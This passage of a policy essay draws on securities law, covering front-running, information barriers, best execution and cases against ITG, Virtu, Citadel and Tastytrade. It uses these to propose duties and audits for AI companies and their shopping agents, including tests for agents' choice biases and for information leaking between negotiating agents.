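The definition of a block also fits AI agents badly. Suppose 5,000 people tell agents built on the same model to buy $200 of a $10 share if it falls 2%. Each order is for about 20 shares, but together they come to about 100,000. Anyone who knew about all the orders could profit as if they knew about one very large buyer. Rule 5270 is written for a single trade that someone has agreed to and perhaps split up, so it probably does not cover orders from 5,000 separate customers. FINRA notes that front-running smaller orders may break its other rules, but those would probably apply to a broker and not to an AI company.

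General securities fraud law might apply to an AI company that trades on its users' requests. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source is fraud. But the Court reasoned that nobody is deceived if the trader tells the source beforehand. An AI company whose terms said "we may trade on your requests" might therefore have a defence that no broker has against Rule 5320.

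### Information barriers

Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires every registered broker or dealer to write and enforce policies "reasonably designed", given the nature of its business, to prevent misuse of important information that is not public. Rule 301(b)(10) is more specific for dark pools and lets only staff who operate the pool, or who check that it complies with the rules, see subscribers' confidential trading information. Since 2018 the SEC has required private venues to put these safeguards in writing.

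An information barrier can also exempt a firm from the ban on trading ahead. If effective controls stop one desk from learning about customer orders held by another, the first desk may keep trading at prices that would have satisfied those customers. For exchange-listed shares, a firm whose market-making desk works this way must explain the arrangement to customers when they open an account and every year afterwards. The brokerage Stifel claimed a version of this exemption for 18 trades ahead of 12 customer orders in the spring of 2014, and FINRA rejected the claim, according to BrokeAndBroker's *FINRA Stuffs Stifel's Trading Ahead Exemptions*.

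The exemption depends on what a trader could have known, which is much easier to check than motive. If a trader bought Ford at 1:59 p.m., a regulator can find out whether the trader had a login to the order database, but nobody can observe why the trader bought.

### ITG's secret trading desk

ITG ran POSIT, one of the first dark pools, and advertised itself as an "agency-only" broker that traded for its customers and never for itself. From April 2010 to July 2011 it also ran a trading desk called Project Omega, which it kept secret from customers, the SEC and its own sales staff. The SEC's order (2015) describes how the desk worked.

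Omega had access to a live feed from a tool that ITG's sales and support teams used. The feed showed each order's customer, stock, direction, size and target price, and which ITG trading program was handling it. In the SEC's example, the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02. Omega sees that a customer wants to buy a share and buys one on a public market at $10.00. When ITG's program sends the customer's order to POSIT, Omega sells the customer that share at $10.02.

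This worked only if the customer's order was set to trade at the public offer price instead of waiting for the $10.01 midpoint. Omega's staff asked POSIT's operators to confirm that the orders Omega wanted to trade with were set up this way. When some trades went through at the midpoint, the executive in charge told his team to find out why.

A separate strategy used a feed of customers' completed trades in other dark pools. If a customer had just sold shares at the midpoint in one of those pools, Omega inferred that more buyers were waiting there. It bought the same stock at the bid on a public market and sold it in that pool at the midpoint. If the customer still had shares to sell, Omega was competing for the buyers the customer had found.

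ITG's compliance department wrote in April 2010 that Omega "will not have access to information regarding POSIT order flow", and issued a broader ban in June. But the executive who ran Omega also managed POSIT and ITG's trading programs, and kept full access to customer data. Omega had its own office, but he kept his old one and moved between the two. Omega's designated supervisor spent at least three-quarters of his time on his old job with customers' trading programs, and sometimes opened Omega's files from his old desk. Across the firm, at least 140 employees could see subscribers' confidential information, including three hourly interns.

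The compliance department discovered the feeds in December 2010, after the chief executive asked for information about Omega for a board presentation. Until then, the executive who ran Omega had misled compliance about its strategies. ITG suspended trading, reprimanded him, and let Omega restart under him within about two weeks. Omega lost the direct feeds but could still see who POSIT's subscribers were. ITG closed Omega in July 2011 and dismissed him.

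Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, 262 million of them with POSIT's subscribers. It took in $2,081,304, or about 0.16 cents a share, far less than the 2 cents in the SEC's example. ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million, including an $18 million penalty that was the SEC's largest to date against a private trading venue.

ITG then settled a second case. The SEC (2018) found that from 2010 to 2015 it had sent out daily lists of the 100 stocks with the most orders or trades of certain kinds in POSIT the day before. It had told some high-frequency trading firms that they could use the lists to find "potential unsatisfied liquidity needs". It had also slowed down some orders from such firms and hidden this from subscribers until late 2016, more than a year after the first settlement. ITG paid $12 million, this time without admitting anything.

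### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas, which received more of Robinhood's S&P 500 orders than any other firm in April 2026, also executes trades for large institutions and trades for itself. In a September 2023 lawsuit, the SEC (2023) alleged that from January 2018 to April 2019 practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including the firm's own traders, could open a database of customers' trades. According to the SEC, staff logged in with two generic usernames and passwords that they shared widely, while Virtu told some institutions that only employees who needed the information could see it.

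The database covered only completed trades, but these can reveal what a customer will do next. If a pension fund buys 100,000 shares on Monday and another 100,000 on Tuesday, a trader who sees both purchases can buy early on Wednesday. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) reports that the SEC did not find that anyone at Virtu traded improperly. (MNPI is material non-public information.) This is weaker evidence of proper conduct than it would be at a firm with individual logins, because a record of a shared login does not show who used it. Alston & Bird also report that Virtu found problems in August 2018 but, by the SEC's account, did not fix them until April 2019.

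The legal outcome was modest. In August 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the SEC's claims, which included fraud based on negligence. The National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier court case had dealt directly with section 15(g). In December 2025 Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent court order not to violate section 15(g), according to the SEC (2025). It did not admit the allegations. The SEC dropped the fraud claims and all its claims against the parent company.

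### What the penalties are likely to deter

ITG's penalty was large enough to discourage deliberate misuse. ITG paid almost ten times what Omega took in, so a firm copying the scheme would expect to lose money if it thought it had more than about a 10% chance of being caught. But ITG is a weak example of deterrence, because part of its later misconduct continued after it had paid.

A penalty as low as Virtu's gives firms little financial reason to build access controls. Suppose proper controls cost $1 million a year and a firm without them has a 10% chance a year of paying $2.5 million. The expected fine is $250,000 a year, so a firm that cared only about fines would skip the controls. A low penalty may be fair when nobody has shown that customers lost money, but poor access records make such losses very hard to show.

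Enforcement has also become less frequent. The SEC (2026) filed 348 actions in the year to September 2026, but 113 of these were only to bar or suspend people after an earlier conviction or court order. That left 235, compared with 431 in fiscal 2024, the last full year under the previous chairman. Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion in 2024 to $343 million, although a few huge cases can swing that total. The current chairman, Paul Atkins, says such figures are not the most telling measure of success. The SEC emphasises that it charged at least one individual in two-thirds of its standalone cases. Charging individuals probably deters better than a fine that shareholders pay, but neither the ITG order nor the Virtu lawsuit charged an individual.

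No regulator examines AI companies for information barriers, so their chance of being penalized is even lower. Customers might punish a firm more severely, as Pipeline's customers did, but only if they learn about the misuse.

### Reading the logs

Many employees at an AI company have legitimate reasons to open its request logs, as many did with ITG's order feed. Engineers look for faults, safety staff look for abuse, and product teams want to know what users are asking for. Most of the 140 ITG employees with access to the feed also worked in technical jobs. A restriction modelled on Rule 301(b)(10) would give access to people who run the assistant or check its compliance, and deny it to anyone who designs competing products, sets retail prices or trades.

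Under such a limit, the Amazon staff who run the shopping assistant could see that thousands of people want a waterproof jacket under $100, but the staff who choose Amazon's own products could not. This would lose a benefit, because a retailer that knows about unmet demand can meet it. Amazon could keep most of that benefit by giving every seller on its marketplace the same summary of demand at the same time as its own product staff.

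Removing names and adding up the requests would not be enough. ITG's lists of 100 stocks contained totals, not individual orders, and trading firms could still use them to find customers who wanted to trade. AI companies already have tools that produce summaries of this kind. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes one called Anthropic Insights. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data for them. The paper also notes that a handful of labs hold the data on real-world use. Letting outsiders ask questions reduces that advantage a little, although a lab still sees everything first.

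An affiliate that trades is the hardest case for the existing rules. If an AI company owned a broker, section 15(g) would require the broker to guard what it learned, but would not apply to the parent that collected the requests. A rule for AI companies would have to apply to the firm that receives the request, whatever its licence.

Most of the checks that lawyers recommend after Virtu would also apply to AI companies. Alston & Bird list a map of where sensitive data is stored, access limited to what each job needs, monitoring for unusual access, regular testing, and a written approval process for exceptions. AI companies would also have to track what goes into training.

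Providers' published terms deal mainly with training. Under the consumer terms Anthropic introduced in autumn 2025, it may train on the chats of people who allow it and keep those chats for up to five years. Its terms for businesses and developers ruled this out. Under its 2025 policies, OpenAI could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and by default it did not train on business customers' data.

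A company that promises not to train on user data can still use it in other ways. OpenAI's privacy policy in 2025 also let it use personal data to develop new product features, which would cover much of what a product team might want from the logs. These terms included no plain ban, like the one in Rule 5320, on using a user's request to compete with that user. The proposed AI AGENT Act would ban secondary use of the data.

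### The Copenhagen dispute

Research is one area where an AI company can compete directly with its users. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology lab. Claude agents searched DNA data and found an unusual repeating pattern beside a known type of enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic said its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

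Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to a New York Times story that also ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The team had not published its findings, but it used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Mestre's concern that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". He said he would stop using Claude, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

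Mestre also said, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic presented the repeating pattern as the new part of the find, since it accepted that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team could not see those transcripts. According to its technical report, a search by about 950 agent sessions ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention, and then "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

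Independent discovery seems the most likely explanation. DNA databases are open to many labs, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic also denied that the Copenhagen team's work reached its lab by either possible route, through the model or through people reading the chats. This denial goes further than the 2025 consumer terms, which would have allowed training on a user's chats with permission.

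Mestre cannot check Anthropic's denial. ITG's compliance department believed for months that Omega had no access to customers' orders, because the man in charge of Omega had misled it. The ITG case is not evidence against Anthropic, and nobody has produced any. An independent auditor could probably settle most of the question by examining the list of the model's training data, the record of who opened the Copenhagen team's chats, and the agents' instructions.

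The conflict of interest will remain whatever happened in this case. Anthropic works with universities and biotech companies to give scientists access to Claude, while publishing findings from its own lab. It also runs a drug-candidate programme while selling a product called Claude Science to drug companies, according to R&D World, and has not said what it would do with promising candidates. Section 15(g) is aimed at brokers in a similar position, who trade for themselves as well as for customers.

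Unpublished research also stays valuable much longer than a stock order, since an idea may take four years to publish. Deleting chats and excluding them from training would come too late to help the Ford customer, but would protect the Copenhagen team quite well.

### One model on both sides of a sale

An AI company may soon supply both the buyer's agent and the seller's agent in the same deal. Securities law allows one firm to serve both sides. Under Rule 5320, a broker holding a customer's order that could trade immediately must try to match it with any suitable order on the other side, at a price no lower than the best bid and no higher than the best offer. These public quotes limit how bad a price either customer can get. Two agents negotiating the price of headphones have no such limits, so the outcome depends much more on what each knows about the other.

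Running both agents on the same model does not by itself breach a barrier. A language model's stored parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what the buyer types remains in the buyer's conversation unless the Provider's systems copy it elsewhere, such as into a memory shared between sessions or a log that the selling agent can search. A Provider could test for leaks by giving the buying agent a decoy budget of $400 in half the trials and $150 in the other half, then recording the selling agent's opening quote before the buyer has sent any message. If the quotes differ between the two halves by more than chance would explain, information is leaking.

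Even a perfect barrier would leave the seller with an advantage, because two copies of a model negotiate in similar ways. Suppose the model tends to open at 80% of its user's limit. A buying agent with a $200 limit offers $160. A selling agent built on the same model, or a shop that has studied it, can work out the limit without any request crossing the barrier, and quote $195. Alavi and Nozari's experiment, in which one model played the buyer, the seller and the reader of their conversations, suggests that the effect could be large, although they did not test other pairings.

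FINRA's exemption would not help here, because it depends on whether one desk could learn about orders held by another, and neither agent has seen the other's instructions. A better test would compare prices. Researchers could keep the buying agent the same, vary the selling agent's model, and repeat the negotiation several hundred times. If buyers paid an average of $188 when both agents used the same model and $180 otherwise, sharing a model would cost them about $8 a sale. The Provider could then vary how its buying agent negotiates, or tell the shopper to use a different company's agent.

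The Provider's staff and software may also see both sides. If an engineer reads both conversations to find out why deals fail, or a supervising agent reads them to close more deals, they are in the same position as the ITG executive who managed both the dark pool and the desk trading in it. Separate offices did not solve that problem at ITG. The Provider would have to give the two jobs to people and systems that can't read each other's records, and accept that some failed deals will go unexplained.

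## Best execution: a duty about the result

A broker can disclose every payment and keep every order secret, and still get its customers bad prices. US brokers therefore also have a duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for a customer's order. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), a version of its best execution rule has existed since 1968. The duty comes partly from agency law, which requires someone acting for another person to act in that person's interest.

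### What reasonable diligence requires

FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". A broker can meet this standard without getting the best price on every trade. Whether it was diligent depends on the market for the share, the size and type of the order, how many markets the broker checked, how easily it could reach the quotes, and the customer's instructions. If a broker buys at $10.02 and a seller offers $10.01 elsewhere a second later, the broker has done nothing wrong. But if the other venue had been cheaper for months and the broker never checked, the broker has probably broken the rule, even if each customer lost only pennies.

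A broker can check each order or carry out "regular and rigorous" reviews at least once a quarter, separately for each share and each type of order. The review must compare the prices the broker's customers get with the prices available at competing markets, including markets the broker does not use. If the difference is material, the broker must change its routing or justify keeping it. For orders that a broker fills from its own account, FINRA expects an order-by-order check because of the conflict of interest. It also warns that matching the best public quote may not be enough, particularly for small orders. A broker can't count payments for order flow in a venue's favour.

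A broker can't pass its duty of best execution on to someone else. When a retail broker sends an order to a wholesaler, both firms owe best execution, though their duties may differ. An account agreement can't remove the duty either. FINRA has found agreements that classify all of a small investor's orders as "not held", which would take those orders out of the Rule 605 and 606 reports, but the broker still owes best execution on them. The main exception is when a customer, without prompting, tells the broker which market to use. The broker can then follow the instruction without looking elsewhere.

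### The Tastytrade fine

In July 2026 FINRA fined Tastytrade, an online broker in Chicago, $850,000. According to FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2017056224801*, the firm sent all its customers' share orders from January 2020 to January 2023 to five market makers, all of which paid for them. From 2020 to 2022 this came to more than 8.8 million orders and 1.7 billion shares.

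A Tastytrade committee reviewed the firm's order routing every quarter, looking at price improvement, speed and how often orders filled. But it looked only at the five market makers that already had the orders, so it could not have discovered that a sixth was better. It also saw only one set of totals for each market maker, so one that was good at filling orders to buy immediately and bad at filling orders that wait for a better price would have looked average. The committee didn't examine how often customers got worse prices than the public quote. Tastytrade neither admitted nor denied the findings.

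FINRA faulted Tastytrade for not making the comparison that would have shown whether customers had lost money, and did not find that they had. If another market maker would have improved prices by 0.1 cents a share, customers lost about $1.7 million, or roughly 19 cents an order, which is twice the fine. Earlier that year, FINRA fined Goldman's Folio Investments $1.3 million for the same failure, after the firm had sent nearly all its orders to three market makers for years, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Goldman's Folio With $1.3M Fine* (2026).

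So best execution is a duty about results, but regulators enforce it mainly by examining how a firm checks its results. That makes it easier to apply to AI agents, because nobody has to prove which purchase would have been best. An agent that compares only the five shops that pay its Provider has the same problem as Tastytrade.

### Citadel Securities and its two price feeds

The closest precedent for an algorithm acting on better information than its customer has is a case against Citadel Securities, one of Robinhood's wholesalers. In January 2017, Citadel Securities agreed to pay $22.6 million over two algorithms it had used between late 2007 and January 2010. The SEC's order (2017) describes how they worked.

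US stock prices reach trading firms by two routes. Each exchange sends its best quotes to a central processor, which combines them into a public feed and works out the best bid and offer in the country. Exchanges also sell direct feeds that list every displayed order. The direct feeds arrive slightly earlier because the central processors take time to combine the data, an average of four to five milliseconds in early 2010. The direct feeds also included odd lots, which the public feed left out. Citadel Securities bought direct feeds from some exchanges, so it could sometimes see a price not in the public feed.

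The first algorithm, FastFill, acted when a direct feed showed a better price than the public one. Suppose a customer wants to buy, the public feed shows a best offer of $10.01, and a direct feed shows $10.00. FastFill immediately sold the customer shares from Citadel Securities' own account, using the $10.01 price. It often took a small amount off that price, such as a tenth of a cent, but often not enough to match the direct feed's price.

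Some customers gained from this. Suppose the exchanges have 100 shares on offer at $10.00, 300 at $10.01 and the rest at $10.02. A customer who wants 100 shares pays FastFill $1,001 instead of $1,000. A customer who wants 1,000 shares pays FastFill $10,010, but would have paid $10,015 on the exchanges because the order would have used up the cheaper offers. The SEC found that FastFill gave many larger orders a better overall price and many smaller ones a worse price.

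When Citadel Securities did not want to hold the position, FastFill filled the customer's order at the public price and, at the same moment, tried to trade at the better price for the firm itself. These attempts covered less than 6.9% of the shares FastFill handled, and about 55% of the attempts succeeded at least in part.

The second algorithm, SmartProvide, acted when the public feed showed a better price than the direct feeds. Suppose the public offer is $10.01 and a direct feed shows $10.02. The price may be rising and the cheaper offer about to disappear, or the cheaper offer may be on an exchange whose direct feed the firm did not use. SmartProvide posted a bid at, say, $10.00 instead of selling to the customer at $10.01 or trying to buy at that price. It then waited for a maximum of one to five seconds, depending on order size.

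About 18% of the shares traded this way, at a price at least a cent better than the public quote. Some of the other orders got a worse price than they would have got immediately. At a saving of exactly one cent a share on the 18%, customers as a group lost money if the other 82% cost them an average of more than 0.22 cents a share extra. The SEC's order does not give enough figures to work out whether customers lost money overall.

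Citadel Securities told some of the brokers it served that a market order was an order to trade at the "best offer (bid) price currently available in the marketplace". The SEC considered this misleading because it suggested that the firm would give customers, or try to get them, the best price it could see on any of its feeds. The investors had no direct contact with Citadel Securities.

The SEC charged Citadel Securities with making misleading statements, which requires proof only of negligence, and not with breaking the duty of best execution. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, repaid $5.2 million in gains plus about $1.5 million in interest, and paid a $16 million penalty. If it had told brokers plainly that it priced orders from the public feed, the SEC would have had a much weaker case.

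A broker's quarterly review would probably have missed all this. FastFill handled about 0.4% of the firm's orders, so a loss of half a cent a share on them would have changed the average by only about 0.002 cents. Its trades also looked good by the usual measure, since they matched or beat the public quote. The loss appears only when the trades are compared with what the firm itself could see.

The same applies to an AI agent that has checked a dozen shops. If a pair of headphones has a list price of $200 and the agent pays $190, the user sees a $10 saving. But if the agent had found the same headphones for $181, the user has lost $9 and has no way to know. A useful duty for AI agents therefore has to measure the result against the offers the agent found as well as public prices.

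### The order protection rule

Customers of FastFill at least got the public quote. A separate rule protects much of that minimum, and the SEC wants to repeal it.

Rule 611, the order protection rule, dates from 2005. WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains that the rule requires exchanges, dark pools, wholesalers and brokers that fill orders themselves to have procedures that prevent trades at worse prices than the best quote on any exchange. If an exchange shows shares for sale at $10.02, a wholesaler generally can't sell to a customer at $10.03 until somebody has bought the cheaper shares. The rule protects only the best quote on each exchange, and only for orders of standard size.

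FINRA's notice lists orders for odd lots and fractional shares among those without such protection. A $200 order at $10 a share is an odd lot of 20 shares, so the AI agent's order in the Ford example already depends on best execution alone.

The SEC proposed the repeal on 11 June 2026. The vote was unanimous, but only three of the five seats were filled, all by Republicans, according to Gillison (2026), in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*. The chairman, Paul Atkins, had voted against the rule as a commissioner in 2005.

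The SEC's main argument is that the rule keeps unnecessary exchanges in business. Brokers have to connect, directly or indirectly, to any exchange that might display the best quote, so even a tiny new exchange gets customers. About eight exchanges traded these shares in 2005, and 17 do now, with three more approved. The SEC estimates that a broker connected to all of them spends about $5.7 million a year on data and connections. Large investors also complain that the rule forces them to buy lots of 100 shares on various exchanges before completing a big trade, which tips off other traders. On this view, the duty of best execution is enough to protect customers.

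Robinhood supports full repeal, according to the SEC's proposal. Haoxiang Zhu, the economist whose model suggested that dark pools can improve public prices, wrote to the SEC in support of keeping the rule with changes.

Citadel Securities also wants to keep the rule. It argued that repeal would make it easier for brokers to ignore better prices on exchanges, so more orders would go to wholesalers and traders would have less reason to post good public quotes (Chmiel, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*). Its objection is more persuasive because it is a wholesaler and might gain those orders, though it also trades on exchanges. It prefers to protect quotes only on exchanges with enough trading. On recent figures, a minimum of 1% of the value traded would leave seven exchanges protected.

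The expected savings are modest. The SEC estimates that firms would save $22.8 million to $45.6 million a year on maintaining their systems, after a one-time cost of $40.9 million to adapt them. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group, doubts that data costs would fall at all, since brokers might still need prices from every exchange to show they had been diligent.

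The rule was still in force in early December 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that comments closed on 17 August and that a senior SEC official said in October that repeal was likely in the first quarter of 2027.

Repeal would make best execution matter more, and that duty works differently from the order protection rule. The order protection rule applies to each trade as it happens, so the wholesaler can't charge $10.03 while the $10.02 offer is available. Under best execution, someone judges later whether the firm's choices were reasonable, often for a whole quarter's trades. The wholesaler could argue, sometimes correctly, that the $10.02 offer was small, slow to reach or expensive to trade with.

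Critics at an SEC roundtable called best execution "neither enforced nor enforceable". SIFMA wants regulators to publish new guidance on it before they repeal Rule 611. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University who also runs a training programme for FINRA, told FINRA that ending Rule 611 makes Rule 5310, its best execution rule, more important.

In July, FINRA asked what that guidance should contain, including whether firms could measure prices against something other than the best public quote, such as a short-term average. Such an average can hide a price rise between a customer's order and the trade, as Pipeline's did. FINRA also asked whether brokers use AI to route orders and whether they need guidance on it. Its rules apply the same way whether a broker uses AI or any other tool.

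### Advertising as a test case

Best execution may be hard to apply to shopping agents because shopping has no official best price. Online advertising has the same difficulty, and US lawmakers and academics have argued for years about whether to borrow stock-market rules for it.

When someone opens a web page, software can auction the advertising space while the page loads. Google supplies tools to both the advertisers who bid and the websites that sell, runs an exchange where they trade, and sells ad space on its own sites, such as YouTube. Each auction is for one reader on one page at one moment, so there is no public quote to compare the price with.

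Dina Srinivasan proposed the stock-market comparison in a 2020 law review article, *Why Google Dominates Advertising Markets*. Srinivasan argued that Google gave its own tools advantages in speed and information on its exchange and favoured its own sites when placing advertisements. Stock-market law addresses such problems by requiring fair access to data and speed, managing intermediaries' conflicts of interest and requiring disclosure about trades. Srinivasan recommended that regulators do the same for advertising.

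The AMERICA Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Republican Mike Lee, would turn part of this into law. Companies with more than $5 billion in digital advertising revenue would have to act in the best interest of the customers for whom they buy or sell ads, and meet transparency requirements. Those with more than $20 billion could not own an exchange while also serving buyers or sellers. Lee first introduced a version in 2022, and the current one is S. 1060, according to PolicyRisk's *AMERICA Act*.

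Courts have dealt with Google under antitrust law instead. AdExchanger's *The AMERICA Act May Finally Bring Much Needed Common Sense Rules* reports that the Justice Department sued in January 2023 and also compared Google's position with Wall Street. In April 2025 a federal judge in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the software that websites use to sell advertising space and for the exchanges that auction it. The Justice Department then asked the court to make Google sell its exchange. Because this was an antitrust case, the judge did not decide whether a company that buys advertisements for a customer owes the customer the best available terms.

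### Whether the analogy fails

M. Todd Henderson, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most detailed objection to the comparison in a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank. During a Senate inquiry, Senator Lee pointed out that ICLE has long received money from Google (Henderson, 2023, *Questions for Response*). Henderson had testified that he was not appearing on Google's behalf, and his arguments deserve an answer either way.

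According to ICLE, stock-market law does not separate brokers from trading venues. Goldman Sachs can fill a customer's order on a venue it owns or from its own shares, and about half of all share trades take place on venues that brokers own. ICLE is right, and this is a good argument against using securities law to justify breaking up Google. But the lack of separation also supports a duty of best execution. As Henderson himself writes, such duties exist partly because the law allows these conflicts of interest. Amazon can similarly show a shopper a jacket from its own warehouse. If lawmakers don't want to ban that, a duty about the result is the obvious alternative.

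Henderson also argues that best execution achieves little, and cites a study in which only about 43% of trades took place at the best public quote. That figure doesn't measure how well customers did, because a trade away from the quote may be at a better price. A customer who pays $10.018 when the best offer is $10.02 falls outside the 43% and has saved money. The small fine for Tastytrade and the complaints at the SEC's roundtable are better evidence for Henderson's point. The duty does seem weak when regulators check it rarely and years late, as they did with Tastytrade, which is a reason to design better checks when copying it.

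ICLE's paper also warns that such a duty needs a large and costly bureaucracy, and that advertising is much more complicated than share trading. Cost is a serious problem, but much of the expense in the stock market comes from connecting to every exchange at very high speed, which a quarterly review doesn't require. A shopping agent's search already runs through software that can record each offer it finds. Someone would still have to check the records, and the benefit on a $15 cable is tiny, so a duty should probably apply only to Providers above a certain size.

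Henderson's central claim is that the law regulates stocks strictly because accurate stock prices matter to the whole economy and to people's savings, and that conflicts of interest are not the main reason. This may well be true of the order protection rule, which exists partly to encourage public quotes. It is less convincing for best execution, because the SEC traces that duty to agency law, which also covers people who buy houses, paintings or cargo for others.

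FINRA's rule still applies where prices are hard to find, and it requires more diligence there. For securities with few quotes, a broker must have a written procedure for finding the best market, look at earlier trades and generally ask other firms for prices. A shopping agent could easily follow the same procedure, and shops usually give a price much faster than bond dealers.

The white paper lists other businesses that have conflicts and no such duty, including eBay, Amazon and pharmacies that sell their own brands next to others. But a pharmacy's customers choose from the shelf themselves, and Amazon's shoppers can scroll past the first results. An agent told to pick a jacket and pay for it is doing a broker's job because it chooses on the shopper's behalf. Henderson's other example, auction houses, is a poor one because an auctioneer normally acts as the seller's agent and owes the seller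 duties.

Henderson (2023), in *Ads Aren't Stocks*, adds that businesses deal with each other in advertising markets, while ordinary Americans have their savings in the stock market. An advertiser with a large budget can hire experts and compare results, but most people who use a shopping agent can't. Although shoppers usually have less at stake than in their pensions, Henderson's distinction is a stronger reason to protect them than to protect advertisers.

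ICLE's criticism therefore seems strongest against forced separation and against borrowing rules that depend on a central price feed. The duty to make a reasonable search and compare the results requires neither forced separation nor a central price feed.

### What "best" means for a pair of headphones

An agent can't be held to the best result until someone defines "best". Suppose a user asks for a particular model of headphones that will arrive by Friday and can be returned. The agent finds three offers.

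| Offer | List price | Delivery | Total | Arrives | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 | $25 | $205 | Monday | Free |
| B | $199 | Free | $199 | Thursday | Free |
| C | $189 | $6 | $195 | Thursday | None |

List price is the easiest benchmark to check, but the best choice by list price is A, which has the highest total cost and arrives too late. Using list price also encourages sellers to cut the price and add the money back in fees. The best choice by delivered cost, the total the user pays including shipping, tax and compulsory charges, is C, but the user could not return those headphones. B is the best choice only by the user's stated criteria.

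A sensible benchmark combines the last two. The agent should first exclude offers that break the user's conditions, then compare the rest on delivered cost. Only B remains, so $199 is the best result. If the agent found the same headphones for $192 from a shop that met both conditions, the benchmark would fall to $192.

The agent would have to record the conditions before it searches. Otherwise it could buy from the seller that pays the highest commission and then justify the choice by adding a condition that favors that seller, such as gift wrapping. It could ask the user to relax a condition ("you could save $4 by giving up returns"), but it should record the question and the answer.

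The exception for customers' instructions needs the same care. If the user says "buy these from Seller A", the agent can reasonably do that without searching. But if the agent suggested Seller A, the choice came from the agent, so it should still have to show that it looked elsewhere.

This benchmark works well for identical products but badly for a request such as "nice headphones for my dad", where people can reasonably disagree about the best answer. For such requests, the duty could still catch the clearest failures by requiring the agent to search a reasonable number of shops, state its reasons, and never choose an offer when another costs less and is at least as good in every respect the user mentioned.

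### Test purchases and logs

Suppose the agent buys a specified model for $199, and an independent search at the same time finds it for $181 on equally good terms. The user paid $18 too much. The agent's log of rejected offers can explain why:

overpayment = (price paid − cheapest suitable offer the agent saw) + (cheapest suitable offer the agent saw − cheapest suitable offer on the market)

If the log contains a suitable offer at $189, the agent overpaid by $10 because it chose badly and by $8 because it didn't search widely enough. The first mistake resembles what happened with FastFill, when the firm saw a better price and did not use it. The second resembles Tastytrade's failure to look beyond the five firms it already used. The Provider would need to fix these mistakes in different ways. Telling them apart would take both the log, which reveals only the $10, and a test purchase, which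 reveals only the $18 total.

Test purchases must come in pairs because prices change constantly. At the same minute, one tester buys through the agent and another searches by hand for the same model, with the same delivery address. The price difference will vary a lot between pairs. If the average overpayment is $6 and a typical pair differs from that average by about $20, then 25 pairs give a margin of error of roughly $8, which is too wide to show that the agent overpays. With 100 pairs the margin is about $4, which would be enough.

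The shop may cause some of the difference. A shop that recognises an AI agent could quote it a higher price, or estimate from the conversation how much the user would pay, as Alavi and Nozari's sales agent could have done. This would appear in the log as a high price in the shop's reply. A good agent might avoid it by comparing the quote with the price on the shop's public page.

An auditor can make testers harder for the Provider to spot by taking a random sample of real requests, removing the names, and repeating each search within minutes of the purchase. This costs less than buying the goods, and the Provider can't know in advance which requests the auditor will choose. The auditor should see the complete log, but sellers should not, because they could use a record of what the user accepted and refused to price their next offer.

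The Provider could then review its results every quarter and compare the shops it uses with shops it doesn't. It would need to do this for each type of product, because an agent can do well on books and badly on electronics. If the overpayment is material, the Provider would have to change how the agent searches or justify leaving it unchanged, as a broker does with its routing.

### How AI agents choose in experiments

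Experiments suggest that agents can fail such tests even when nobody pays them to steer users. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row, but different models preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products tagged "sponsored" and favour those the platform endorsed. They also favoured lower prices and better ratings, but how strongly varied widely between models. When another AI made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the buying agent, the seller could gain a substantially larger share of sales.

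*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) tested agents that negotiate with many sellers at once. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when they had perfect search results, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All of them tended to accept the first proposal. Replying quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality.

These were simulated markets, and newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the size of the errors has probably changed. The kind of error still matters for the design of a duty. A ban on commissions would not address an agent's preference for the top row, but a duty about the result would cover it, since a user gains nothing from a product's position on a page. The Provider can easily test for this preference by giving the agent the same twelve offers in 20 different orders and counting how often its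 choice changes. If the agent pays $181 in some runs and $199 in others for identical headphones on identical terms, its choice is costing some users $18.

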